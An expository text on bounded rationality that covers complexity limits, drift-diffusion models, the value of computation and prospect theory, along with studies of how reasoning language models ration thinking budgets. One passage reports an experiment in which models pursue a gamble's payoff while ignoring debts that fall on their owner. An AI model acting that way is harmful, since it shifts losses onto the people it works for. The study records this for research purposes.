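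Other problems allow only a weaker guarantee. Suppose the manager wants to watch every corridor with as few cameras as possible, and a camera at a junction covers all the corridors that meet there. She can pick any unwatched corridor, put a camera at each end, and repeat until every corridor is watched. The corridors she picks share no junctions, so even the best plan needs a separate camera for each of them. Her plan uses two for each, so it uses at most twice as many cameras as necessary.

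Or suppose she wants to divide chemicals between two stores to separate as many dangerous pairs as possible. An efficient algorithm can guarantee about 87.8% of the best result. According to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), researchers had proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee less than about 1.41 times the minimum number of cameras, or more than 94.1% of the best separation. It was still unknown whether efficient algorithms could improve on the known guarantees within those limits.

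For some problems, guaranteeing even a poor approximation is NP-hard. Suppose some pairs of safeguards interfere with each other, and the manager wants the largest set that contains no such pair. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee her a set even 1% as large as the best one.

### The complexity results of October 2026

In October 2026, AI systems settled two of the assumptions behind claims that rational choice is intractable. P versus NP remains open.

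| Claim | Position since October 2026 |
|---|---|
| No efficient algorithm always finds the best combination | Unchanged, because it rests on P ≠ NP |
| For many problems, the time needed to find the best answer grows exponentially | Weaker, though a slightly milder claim is still plausible |
| For some problems, no efficient algorithm can improve on the known near-best guarantees | Stronger, because it now needs only P ≠ NP |
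| No efficient algorithm always makes the best decision from a complex signal | Unchanged, because it also follows from P ≠ NP |

The stronger claim follows from the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some solution obeys nearly all the rules from puzzles in which every solution breaks nearly all of them. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on October 6, with a certificate that a computer can check. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for a range of problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than one of the main approximation methods. It is therefore NP-hard to guarantee at most 1.99 times the minimum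 number of cameras, or at least 88% of the best separation of chemicals. A manager who settles for "nearly the best" on such problems still faces the limit on computation.

The weaker claim rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, according to which any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both published AI-generated algorithms that refute it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

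2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than n, but faster than n^0.99 or n raised to any other fixed power less than 1. The result is therefore compatible with an older, weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. That hypothesis implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero.

Brunner and colleagues show that if this older hypothesis is true, many earlier results still hold with slightly smaller exponents. For a travelling salesman on a flat map, the Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, while the older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49. The difference hardly matters to someone who has to decide, because even an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.9) steps, which would refute the older hypothesis too, would need about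 2⁵⁰¹ steps for 1,000 choices.

In theory, the new algorithms also solve some related problems faster, including the one about cameras. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that they do not obviously help when the solution must meet a condition as a whole, such as the chosen sites forming a connected network.

None of this makes any real decision faster. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones. After several improvements, his estimate for general 3-SAT was a problem with 2 to the power of 8.6 billion choices. He also found that no algorithm built in the same way can gain anything on problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ choices, whereas the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. OpenAI's algorithm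 needs even larger problems than Anthropic's.

The refutation still shows the risk of relying on unproved hypotheses. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that current techniques are far from proving lower bounds for general computers without such hypotheses. A theorist who says that people cannot maximise should therefore state which assumption the claim depends on.

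*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) relies on assumptions that the October results did not affect. It considers a decision-maker who knows exactly how a device turns the state of the world into a signal, but has no table of how likely each signal is in each state. Suppose the manager hears an alarm and can evacuate the plant or stay. Evacuating is worth 8 whether or not there is a leak. Staying is worth 10 without a leak and 1 with one. If she ignores the alarm and always evacuates, she gets at least 80% of the best value she could expect. Liu proved that if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 80% of that value after every signal from every possible device, even when each device has only two signals.

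His proof relies on a device with a hard logical problem built into it, so the result need not apply to ordinary devices such as smoke alarms. If a device has few possible signals, the manager can simulate it many times and do nearly as well as possible on average, but she cannot be sure of choosing well after every signal.

### Speed and error in people

People usually decide long before they could complete such calculations. Psychologists describe quick choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 in a theory of memory. A person's evidence starts at zero and changes from moment to moment. On average it moves towards the right answer at a speed v, called the drift, but random noise of size s also pushes it up and down. She chooses the right answer if the evidence reaches a boundary at +a first, and the wrong one if it reaches −a first.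 The model then gives

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1. The table shows the results when drift and noise are both 1. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Boundary | Mean decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2.99 | 0.2% |

A person who halves her boundary from 1 to 0.5 decides more than three times as fast and makes more than twice as many errors. If she raises it from 2 to 3, she takes about one more unit of time per decision and avoids fewer than two errors per hundred decisions. How high she should set it depends on how much she loses from delays and from errors.

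The boundary resembles an aspiration level, since she stops when the evidence is good enough. But Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that if the evidence is of steady quality, stopping at a fixed level is also optimal in one respect, because no other rule with the same error rates is faster on average.

Haste can also increase the effect of bias. Suppose the evidence starts at −0.25 instead of zero, because habit or first impressions favour the wrong answer. With a boundary of 1, errors rise from 12% to 21%. With a boundary of 0.5, they rise from 27% to 54%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The same bias adds three times as many errors when the person decides quickly, because they gather too little evidence to overcome it.

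In experiments published in 2017, Michael Kirchler and colleagues tested how haste affects risky choices among more than 1,700 people in three countries. Some participants had to answer within seven seconds, while others had to wait at least seven or twenty seconds. Under time pressure, people took fewer risks when they could only gain and more risks when they could only lose. The effect was stronger and more reliable for losses. The researchers estimated random error separately from attitudes to risk, so carelessness alone does not explain the shift.

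People may start out leaning towards a sure gain and away from a sure loss, which would fit the model, but the experiments did not test that explanation. Whatever the explanation, analysts should be careful with surveys that people answer at leisure, because an operator with seconds to choose between a certain small loss and a gamble on a large one may gamble more readily than her survey answers suggest.

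### Anytime algorithms and deadlines

An anytime algorithm gives an answer whenever someone stops it, and the answer tends to be better the longer it has run. The safety manager could use one to choose among her 60 safeguards. The computer starts with any plan she can afford, tries replacing one safeguard with another, and keeps each change that improves the plan. She has a tolerable plan after a minute and probably a better one after an hour. A method that produces its answer only at the end would leave her without a plan if the inspector arrived before it finished.

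A deadline also affects which work is worth doing in advance. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, scores an on-time answer by its quality and a late one as zero. In an invented example from the paper, four blocks of information arrive one second apart, starting at zero seconds. The input ends at four seconds, and the answer is due at 4.5.

If the system knows the question from the start, it needs a quarter of a second per block and answers at 4.25 seconds. If the question comes at the end, the same work finishes at 5.25 seconds, which is too late, and the system scores nothing. The system could instead index everything as it arrives and answer any question by 4.25 seconds, but this takes 3.25 seconds of processing instead of 1.25. If it guesses the question in advance and is right 60% of the time, it answers on time only 60% of the time. The controllers of a plant face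 a similar choice when they decide whether to prepare for one emergency or for many.

A reasoning model can work like an anytime algorithm. Its users or developers set a budget, a limit on the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it may write before answering. If the model reaches the limit, the software ends its reasoning and makes it answer based on the reasoning it has done so far.

### Fast and slow readings of an eye chart

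Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, compared quick and slow answers on a task that most children can do. Opticians test patients who cannot read by showing them charts of the letter E turned in four directions and asking which way each one points. The researchers gave four AI models charts of this kind, with 61 letters each, through their ordinary chat interfaces, in a fast mode and a thinking mode. They report median times for three of the models.

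| Model | Fast: correct | Fast: time | Thinking: correct | Thinking: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 64.1% | 8 s | 96.6% | 85 s |
| GPT | 97.0% | 70 s | 93.3% | 104 s |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 11 s | 64.4% | 46 s |

The fourth model, Claude, improved only from 76.3% to 78.9%. The researchers timed the answers with a stopwatch and did not always record the model's version. With the same full instructions, Claude scored 98.6% through a programming interface but about 72% in the chat window in fast mode. The figures therefore describe these products at these settings, and another version of the same model might do better or worse.

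Errors in fast mode were mostly systematic. When Grok misread a letter, it answered "right", the direction a normal E points, 73% of the time. Claude misread every letter on the chart of upward-pointing Es, usually as pointing down. Like a person who starts with a prejudice and a low boundary, a model that answers quickly may rely on what is usual. A user who looked for inconsistent answers would seldom notice these errors, because in fast mode the models gave every letter on a uniform chart the same label at least 96% of the time.

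More thinking corrected most of Grok's errors but introduced some into GPT's answers. In thinking mode, 80% of GPT's errors were letters it misread as pointing up, mainly on the easy chart of normal Es. Wasif and colleagues suggest that GPT sometimes abandoned a correct first impression as it reasoned. Long reasoning may also make a model's errors less consistent.

### Accuracy against thinking budget

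In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (November 2026) took more detailed measurements of a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B. With a budget of about 32,000 tokens, the model solved 73.2% of 1,276 hard problems and ran out of budget on 213. When Lorup let it continue those 213 up to about 80,000 tokens, it solved 32 more, which raised its accuracy to about 75.7%.

He also tried using the extra computation for repeated attempts, and counted the most common answer as the model's choice. The next table gives the results for 498 other problems.

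| Attempts | Average tokens per problem | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 86.5% |
| 2 | 31,400 | 86.4% |
| 3 | 47,800 | 87.9% |
| 4 | 63,800 | 88.3% |

Quadrupling the computation improved the result by less than two percentage points. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, but not errors the model makes every time.

Every 2,048 tokens, Lorup made the model state the answer it would give if it had to stop there. On the hard problems, 54% of its thinking came after it had settled on its final answer, and on a second set 64% did. But one can tell that an answer has settled only in hindsight. When Lorup stopped the model as soon as three of these answers in a row agreed, its accuracy fell by 2.4 to 9.2 points, because some of those answers were wrong and the model would later have corrected them.

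Lorup removed some of the waste by training the model on its own shortest correct solutions. The new version used about a third fewer tokens and was almost exactly as accurate on nearly 9,000 problems. But with the longer limit of 80,000 tokens, it solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems, so the training had also removed some necessary thinking.

Lorup cites earlier research which found that when a model attempts the same problem several times, its shorter attempts are more often right. A long attempt is often long because the model started badly or the problem is hard, much as patients who stay longest in hospital tend to be the most seriously ill. Cutting the attempt short would not correct it, so the finding does not contradict the benefit of a larger budget.

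Suppose a model faces 100 problems. It finishes 70 of them quickly and gets 95% of those right. The other 30 need more thinking. With a small computing budget, the model has to stop early and guess on these, and it gets 20% right. With a large budget, it gets 50% right. The larger budget raises overall accuracy from 72.5% to 81.5%, even though the model's long answers are right less often than its short ones. To judge whether more thinking helps, an analyst therefore has to compare results on the same problems under different budgets, because comparing long answers with short ones mixes the effect of thinking time with the difficulty of the problems.

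### Models told to answer fast

A shortage of computing time can also change how much risk a model takes. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) gave language models $1 and three rounds of a game. In each round, a silver coin pays $1 for certain, while a gold coin is equally likely to win or lose $10. A player who runs out of money has to stop.

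Working backwards from the last round shows that starting with the gold coin leads to an average of $6.88 at the end, while starting with silver leads to $6.50. Gold does better, even though it pays nothing on average, because under the rules as the models interpreted them, a player with $1 who loses $10 ends the game with nothing and doesn't owe the other $9.

Three reasoning models (OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7) chose gold when the researchers told them to compute as much as they needed, but switched to silver when told to answer fast and intuitively. Two models without reasoning training also chose silver. In a game of ten rounds, where silver is the better first choice, every model chose it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a statistical result, and newer models may behave differently.

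The hurried models made a mistake under the rules of the game, but that mistake would benefit an owner who has to pay the model's debts. If she counts the missing $9 as her own loss, three silver coins leave her with $4 for certain, while one gold coin followed by silver leaves her with $2 on average and a 50% chance of owing $9. More computing time helped the models pursue the goal as they interpreted it, which made them more dangerous to anyone whose losses the goal left out.

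## Deciding how long to think

The safety manager could let her computer search another hour for a better plan, or accept the plan she has and start fitting valves. If she can estimate what the hour would cost and how much the plan would improve, she can weigh thinking like any other expense. Bounded rationality might then be just rational choice with the cost of thinking included.

### Paying for information and thought

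The economist George Stigler applied this idea to shopping in 1961. Suppose insurers charge between 500 and 700 for the same policy, all prices in that range are equally common, and each call for a quote costs the house owner 12 in time and trouble. Her lowest quote averages 600 after one call, 567 after two, 550 after three and 540 after four. The third call saves her 17 on average and the fourth only 10, so she should make three. She will probably miss the lowest price on the market, but further calls would cost more than they save on average.

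The statistician I. J. Good extended the idea from gathering facts to thinking about them. In 1971 he defined "type II" rationality as maximising expected utility after allowing for the cost of deliberation. Simon once came close to the same view. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) quotes his 1976 remark that the overall problem is to find the best decision "net of computational costs".

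Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, define the value of computation as the improvement that a piece of thinking can be expected to make to a decision, minus the cost of that thinking. Suppose the manager has to choose between two ventilation systems. System A is worth 60 to her. System B is worth either 30 or 70, with equal chance, and a simulation would show which. Without it she should choose A, because B is worth only 50 on average. With it, she has a 50% chance of learning that B is worth 70 and switching, and otherwise she keeps A:

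½ × 70 + ½ × 60 = 65

The simulation raises her expected result from 60 to 65, so it is worth running only if running it loses her less than 5. If it loses her 3, its value of computation is 2.

The simulation benefits her only because it might change her mind. If B were worth either 42 or 58, she would gain nothing from the simulation, because she would choose A whatever the result. If B were worth either 10 or 90, she would gain 15.

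A rough test can be worth much less than its accuracy suggests. If a quick test is right about B 80% of the time, then after a good result B is worth 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 on average, only 2 more than A. A good result comes up half the time, so the test is worth 1. A test that is right 75% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a good result B is worth 60 on average, the same as A.

Two of these 75% tests can still be worth running together. If the tests' errors are independent and both tests favour B, the chance that B is the good system rises to 90%, and B is worth 66 on average. Both tests favour B 31% of the time, so the pair is worth about 1.9. A manager who judges each test as if it were her last would never run the first one. *Learning to select computations* (2017) notes that this shortcut is optimal when each step of thinking helps less than the one before, but leads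 to too little thinking otherwise.

### Choosing a method in advance

Instead of judging each step of thinking, a designer can choose a whole program. Russell and Subramanian call a machine bounded-optimal if no other program that it could run would do better on average in the situations it will face. In symbols, its program is the l that maximises

V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, E is the set of situations with their probabilities, and V is the average utility that results. A chess program that always finds the perfect move but loses on time scores badly by this standard.

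Suppose a control computer has to recommend a response to a gas alarm. A checklist takes 1 minute and gives a response worth 40 points, a short simulation takes 3 minutes and gives one worth 60, and a full simulation takes 8 minutes and gives one worth 80. When time runs out, the computer recommends the best response it has found. If it has found none, it scores zero.

| Situation | Checklist | Short simulation | Full simulation | Checklist, then short simulation |
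|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after 5 minutes | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Each minute costs 2 | 38 | 54 | 64 | 52 |
| Each minute costs 12 | 28 | 24 | −16 | 12 |
| Deadline equally likely at any time within 10 minutes | 36 | 42 | 16 | 48 |

Russell and Subramanian proved that with a known deadline or a fixed cost per minute, no sequence of methods beats the best single one. When the deadline is uncertain, as in the last row, running a quick method first can be better because the computer then has an answer to use if time runs out. Their example was a machine that has to sort each letter before the next one arrives.

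### Attention as a limited supply

People also ignore freely available information. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, explains this by treating a person as a communication channel that can carry only so much information at a time, so attending to one thing leaves her less capacity for others. In one of his models, a person divides her spending between two periods. If she knew exactly how much wealth she had, she would spend half of it in the first period. If she knows only roughly, she spends less than half on average, as a precaution.

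Sims measures attention in bits, but he warns that bits do not reflect all the resources needed to get information. A clinical trial and a look outside to check for rain each provide one bit if yes and no are equally likely, but the trial costs far more.

Another version of the theory gives the decision-maker a habit and charges her for departing from it. If q(a) is the probability that she would choose option a out of habit, and U(a) is its utility, she chooses it with probability

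P(a) = q(a) × exp(β × U(a)) / Z

where exp(x) means e to the power x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) derives the rule by maximising expected utility minus an information cost, which grows as her choices depart from her habit. The price of information is 1/β. If β is zero, she simply follows her habit, and as β grows without limit, she becomes perfectly rational.

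Suppose an operator responds to alarms by closing valve A 80% of the time and valve B 20% of the time. For the current alarm, closing A is worth 60 and closing B is worth 70.

| β | Chance that she closes B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 97% |

With β at 0.1, her choices are worth 64 on average, minus 1.1 for information, which leaves about 63. Habit alone would give her 62. Always closing B would give her 70, minus 16 for information, which leaves 54. By this standard, the best she can do is close the worse valve 60% of the time.

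A satisficer can produce exactly the same choices. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe an agent that draws options at random according to its habits, compares each one with an aspiration level, and accepts or rejects it with some randomness. Suppose the operator's aspiration level is 70. She always accepts B, and she accepts A, which falls 10 short, with probability exp(−0.1 × 10), or 37%. On each draw, she has a 20% chance of thinking of B and taking it, and a 29% chance of thinking of A and taking it. If she takes neither, she draws again. She needs about two draws on average and ends up with B 40% of the time, without calculating the cost of information. An observer who sees only her choices therefore cannot tell whether she balanced costs and benefits or took the first valve that seemed good enough.

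### Bias as a way of saving effort

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied the same reasoning to mental shortcuts and called the approach resource-rational analysis. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) states their criterion that a person should use, of all the heuristics a brain can run in a given environment, the one with the highest expected utility after a deduction for the time and mental resources it takes.

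This can explain anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen. Suppose an engineer estimates the cost of a repair after seeing the figure 20, when the true cost is 100. She starts at 20 and adjusts. Each round of thought halves her error but takes time worth 3 to her, and she loses 1 for each unit of error. Four rounds reduce the error from 80 to 5. A fifth would save only 2.5, so she stops at 95. Had she first seen 180, she would have stopped at 105. If each round took time worth 12, she would stop after two rounds, at 80 or 120. Her answers are biased towards the anchor, and more so when she is in a hurry, but removing the rest of the bias would take time worth more to her than the added accuracy.

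*Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) interprets biases in general as a trade-off between the consequences of errors and the time needed to reduce them. According to *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), limited resources force people to use heuristics, and the resulting errors disappoint psychologists. The same limits have also made people very good at using what computing power they have, which impresses computer scientists.

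The explanation can become untestable if a researcher sets the penalty for each round of thinking after seeing the answers, because she can choose a value that fits them. A penalty of 3 per round accounts for an estimate of 95, and a penalty of 12 for one of 80. To test the theory, she has to measure the penalty in one task and use it to predict the bias in another.

Thorstad points out in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* that a simple rule can be rational even when thinking takes no time or effort, as take-the-best was when data were scarce.

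### Simon's answer

In all these examples, the decision-maker or designer knows the costs and likely gains of thinking. The house owner knows how quotes vary, and the manager knows that B is worth either 30 or 70. In his Nobel lecture, Simon objected to Stigler's theory on the grounds that people usually lack this knowledge. Someone who faces a problem too complex to optimise would also have to estimate the costs and returns of further search. An aspiration level allows her to stop without those estimates.

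The calculation can go wrong if the estimates are wrong. If the manager believes that B is worth either 42 or 58, she will see no point in a simulation that would actually gain her 5. If she has never heard of B, she cannot consider simulating it. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) allows for options that a person never considers, because the best use of limited attention can give some options zero probability of being chosen. But ignoring those options is an optimal decision, whereas the engineer who planned a flood wall without thinking of the upstream meadows had made no decision about them.

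### The regress and how to stop it

Working out whether to think further also takes thought. Suppose the manager's simulation gains her 5 and costs 3, but she has to spend another 2.5 to establish that it is worth running. She ends up 0.5 worse off than if she had chosen A straight away. She could first consider whether the estimate is worth making, but that takes time too, and so does deciding whether to consider it.

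Deciding how to divide thinking time can also be very hard. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, imagine a newspaper company that has to plan delivery routes in three cities before morning. It knows exactly how much it will save for any amount of computing time spent on each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, the best plan changes entirely, and the company can save 4 by spending all six on the third city.

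Conitzer and Sandholm proved that dividing time in this way is NP-hard, even with perfect forecasts. It becomes easy if each extra hour helps less than the one before, but many programs don't meet this condition because they need time to set up before they achieve anything. Near-best divisions may also be easy to find, as they were for the safety manager's budget. Planning is harder still without perfect forecasts. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who laid the foundations of the theory, considered it intractable to find the best sequence of computations.

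An agent can stop the regress with a rule that takes little computation, such as judging each step of thinking as if it were the last. Russell and Subramanian observe that simple rules of this kind have worked well in practice, for example in limiting how far chess programs look ahead, but they see no reason to think the rules are optimal. An agent that uses such a rule because it works well enough is satisficing at a higher level, in its choice of rule.

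Others reply that only the theorist has to do the calculation. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) emphasises that agents in the information-cost model cannot reason about their resource costs and merely choose as if they had incurred information costs. This is Friedman's "as if" defence again, and it is equally doubtful where people get little practice.

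Bounded optimality offers a better solution, because the designer only has to find a good stopping rule once. If finding it takes 100,000 units of effort and the machine uses it a million times, that is 0.1 units per decision. Evolution and learning can take the designer's place. For example, in *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small language model to begin each answer to a maths problem by choosing whether to answer at once, think briefly or think at length. It solved about 78% of new problems, close to the original model's score. Its answers were more accurate when it chose to think less, which suggests that it had learned to recognise easy problems. Oh and Gobet describe another method, in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that made the correct answer more likely and penalised it for every token.

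But finding the best program is still a problem for the designer. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold any of 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one must be the best under tournament rules, but they admit they cannot yet say which. In practice, a designer stops at a program that does well enough. Evolution and learning also need feedback, so the rules they produce may work badly in rare disasters or new environments. Settling once how long to think explains how an agent can avoid an endless regress, but it does not guarantee that the agent thinks for the best length of time.

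### Where the two theories predict different behaviour

Suppose an inspector examines valve designs one at a time and must decide when to stop. She could weigh the benefits of searching further against the time and effort it takes, in which case her decision depends on what she expects from the remaining designs. A satisficer would instead stop at the first design that meets her standard, which depends on her past experience.

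| Change | Inspector who weighs costs | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|
| Each improvement in a valve becomes more valuable | Searches longer | No change while her standard stays the same |
| Examining a design becomes cheaper | Searches longer | No change while her standard stays the same |
| Past searches went unusually well, but she knows that the remaining designs are no better than usual | No change | Raises her standard and searches longer |

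People may combine the two. Most subjects in Caplin, Dean and Martin's experiment satisficed, but their standards changed with the environment.

If a regulator doubles the fine for a missed fault, inspectors who know about the fine and weigh it against the effort of looking further will look harder. Satisficers will carry on as before unless the fine changes what they regard as good enough, so the regulator might achieve more with them by writing a stricter standard.

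### How well language models ration computation

Researchers can vary a language model's thinking budget much more easily than a person's. If anchoring and similar biases result from stopping early, a larger budget should reduce them. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested this idea on reasoning models and found evidence against it.

Other researchers have given models several problems and a single budget, so that thinking about one leaves less for the rest. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. The budget for each set was either 20% or 80% of what the model used when it had no limit. The researchers also ran each model on every problem separately at several budgets, to calculate how many it could have solved if it had divided the shared budget optimally.

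In 71 of 72 comparisons, the models solved fewer problems than the best division of their budget would have allowed, and in the other they solved the same number. Without tools, they fell short by an average of 1.16 problems per set. With tools and the smaller budget, GPT-5.5 solved 1.8 of six abstract problems when it could have solved 4.9.

Even a perfectly rational solver would show some gap, because the best division depends on knowing in advance how much thought each problem needs. An equal split requires no such knowledge, and at the larger budget and without tools, it beat the divisions that at least three of the six models chose. The comparison favors the equal split, because Wang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any recorded attempt had succeeded within its share of the budget.

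Wang and colleagues then made three of the models look at every problem before working further on any of them. This raised all three models' scores in programming, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rising from 2.6 to 4.1, but it lowered the score of another model, Hy-3, from 1.2 to 0.5 in abstract reasoning. The researchers' explanation is that a programmer can run tests and quickly see which problems deserve more work, whereas a brief look at an abstract puzzle reveals little.

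In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models maths exams with one budget for all the questions and stated how many points each question was worth. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. In the table, a correlation of 0 means that effort was unrelated to a question's position or value, and a negative correlation with position means that later questions got less effort. The last column compares the models' scores with those they got by answering each question separately with an equal share of the budget.

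| Questions in the exam | Correlation of effort with position | Correlation of effort with value | Score compared with an equal split, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.00 | +2.6 |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.04 | −0.4 |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | −5.0 |

When easy questions were worth the most, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower if the hard questions came first. In exams of 20 questions, an instruction to plan raised the share of questions that five of the models seriously attempted from 40% to 54%, but it did not lead them to favour the more valuable questions.

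In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Dipta (2026) had models commit to a plan before starting. Each model received a pool of about 30 problems and half the tokens it would need to attempt them all. It had to state which problems it would attempt, in what order, and how many tokens it would spend on each. A random order scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. Across 20 models in 30 configurations, the plans averaged 0.10 when only the total budget was enforced, and −0.60 when the limits for each problem were also enforced.

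The second figure makes the plans look worse than they were, because the random order had no token limit for each problem. But the models had misjudged how much thinking each problem would take them, and this was their main error. When Al Nazi and Dipta kept the chosen problems, the order and the total budget but divided the tokens equally, they recovered 57% of the difference between the two scores. When they gave each problem the tokens it had actually needed plus 20%, they recovered 89%.

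Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They gave four models 3,000 puzzles that amount to finding which two of 3 to 16 switches control a light, using records of past trials. A solver can test one pair of switches at a time against all the records, or it can go through the records one by one and cross out the pairs that each record rules out. The second method takes more memory but can save a lot of work. As the number of switches grew, the models moved from the first method to the second.

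They made this change less often, or hardly at all, when the light came on only if exactly one of the two switches was on. Crossing out saves less work in that case. Suppose 8 of 16 switches are on. One record of the light being on then leaves 28 of the 120 possible pairs if the light needs both switches on, and 64 if it needs exactly one on.

Hu and colleagues conclude that models can learn to use computation sensibly without being rewarded for saving it. But they never varied the penalty for thinking longer, so they did not test whether the models respond to one. They also acknowledge that long reasoning may occur because a model has difficulty keeping track of many possibilities, rather than because it is using resources deliberately.

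These results are compatible with the failures on shared budgets. Fan and colleagues also found that models used more tokens on harder questions, though the correlation fell from 0.33 in exams of 5 questions to 0.11 in exams of 20. A model can adapt its effort to the current problem without comparing it with later ones. It has to make that comparison to ration a shared budget well, because tokens used on one problem are no longer available for another, where they might achieve more.

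Designers can build this comparison into the system. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly chooses how to use its remaining computation. The agent outperformed the alternatives in every matched comparison at the main budgets, across four benchmarks and three leading models. Newer models may divide a budget better without such help, but Wang and colleagues found that a model's general ability did not predict how well it did this. An operator who gives a model 20 alarms to investigate would therefore be wise to put the most dangerous first or give each alarm its own budget.

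## Systematic errors when people and language models choose between gambles

People also depart from expected utility theory when they know the exact odds, have only two options and face no deadline. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. Kahneman and Tversky later asked 72 people to make two choices in a version with smaller prizes.

| Choice | Option | Chosen by |
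|---|---|---|
| First | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| First | 2,500 (33%), 2,400 (66%) or nothing (1%) | 18% |
| Second | 2,400 (34%) or nothing | 17% |
| Second | 2,500 (33%) or nothing | 83% |

Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Someone who prefers the certain 2,400 in the first choice must have

u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400)

Subtracting 0.66 × u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500). She should therefore also prefer the 34% chance of 2,400 in the second choice, but most people don't. No utility function fits both majority choices, however cautious the person is, and 61% of the participants made both of those choices.

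The pattern breaks the independence axiom. In the first choice, both options include a 66% chance of 2,400. The second choice replaces that shared 2,400 with nothing and leaves everything else the same, so under the axiom a person's preference should not change. When Savage first saw Allais's problem, he picked the options that broke his own axiom. On reflection, he decided he had made a mistake and changed his answer. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable and the axiom was wrong.

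### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky designed prospect theory to predict such choices, whether or not they are reasonable. Their revised version of 1992, cumulative prospect theory, measures each outcome x as a gain or loss from a reference point, which is usually what the person has now. It then replaces utility with a value v and probability with a weight w:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

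w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The exponent 0.88 means that each extra unit of gain or loss matters slightly less than the one before. The factor 2.25 is the loss aversion coefficient, which makes a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain. Kahneman and Tversky estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which gives these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
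|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 94.5% |

People overweight small probabilities, underweight large ones, and react most strongly to changes near 0% and 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Russian roulette. People would pay more to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber revolver than to remove one of four, although both lower the chance of death by about 17 percentage points.

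The same curve explains the Allais choices. Raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 8.8 percentage points to its weight, while raising it from 33% to 34% adds only 0.5. People therefore prefer the certain 2,400 in the first choice and the larger prize in the second.

The 1992 version of the theory is called "cumulative" because it weights the chance of winning at least a given amount. A prize's own weight is how much including that prize raises this weighted chance. If the theory weighted each probability separately, ten different prizes just under 100, each with a 1% chance, would get a total weight of 55%, while a single 10% chance of 100 would get only 18.6%. The theory would then predict that people prefer the ten smaller prizes, even though the total chance of winning is the same.

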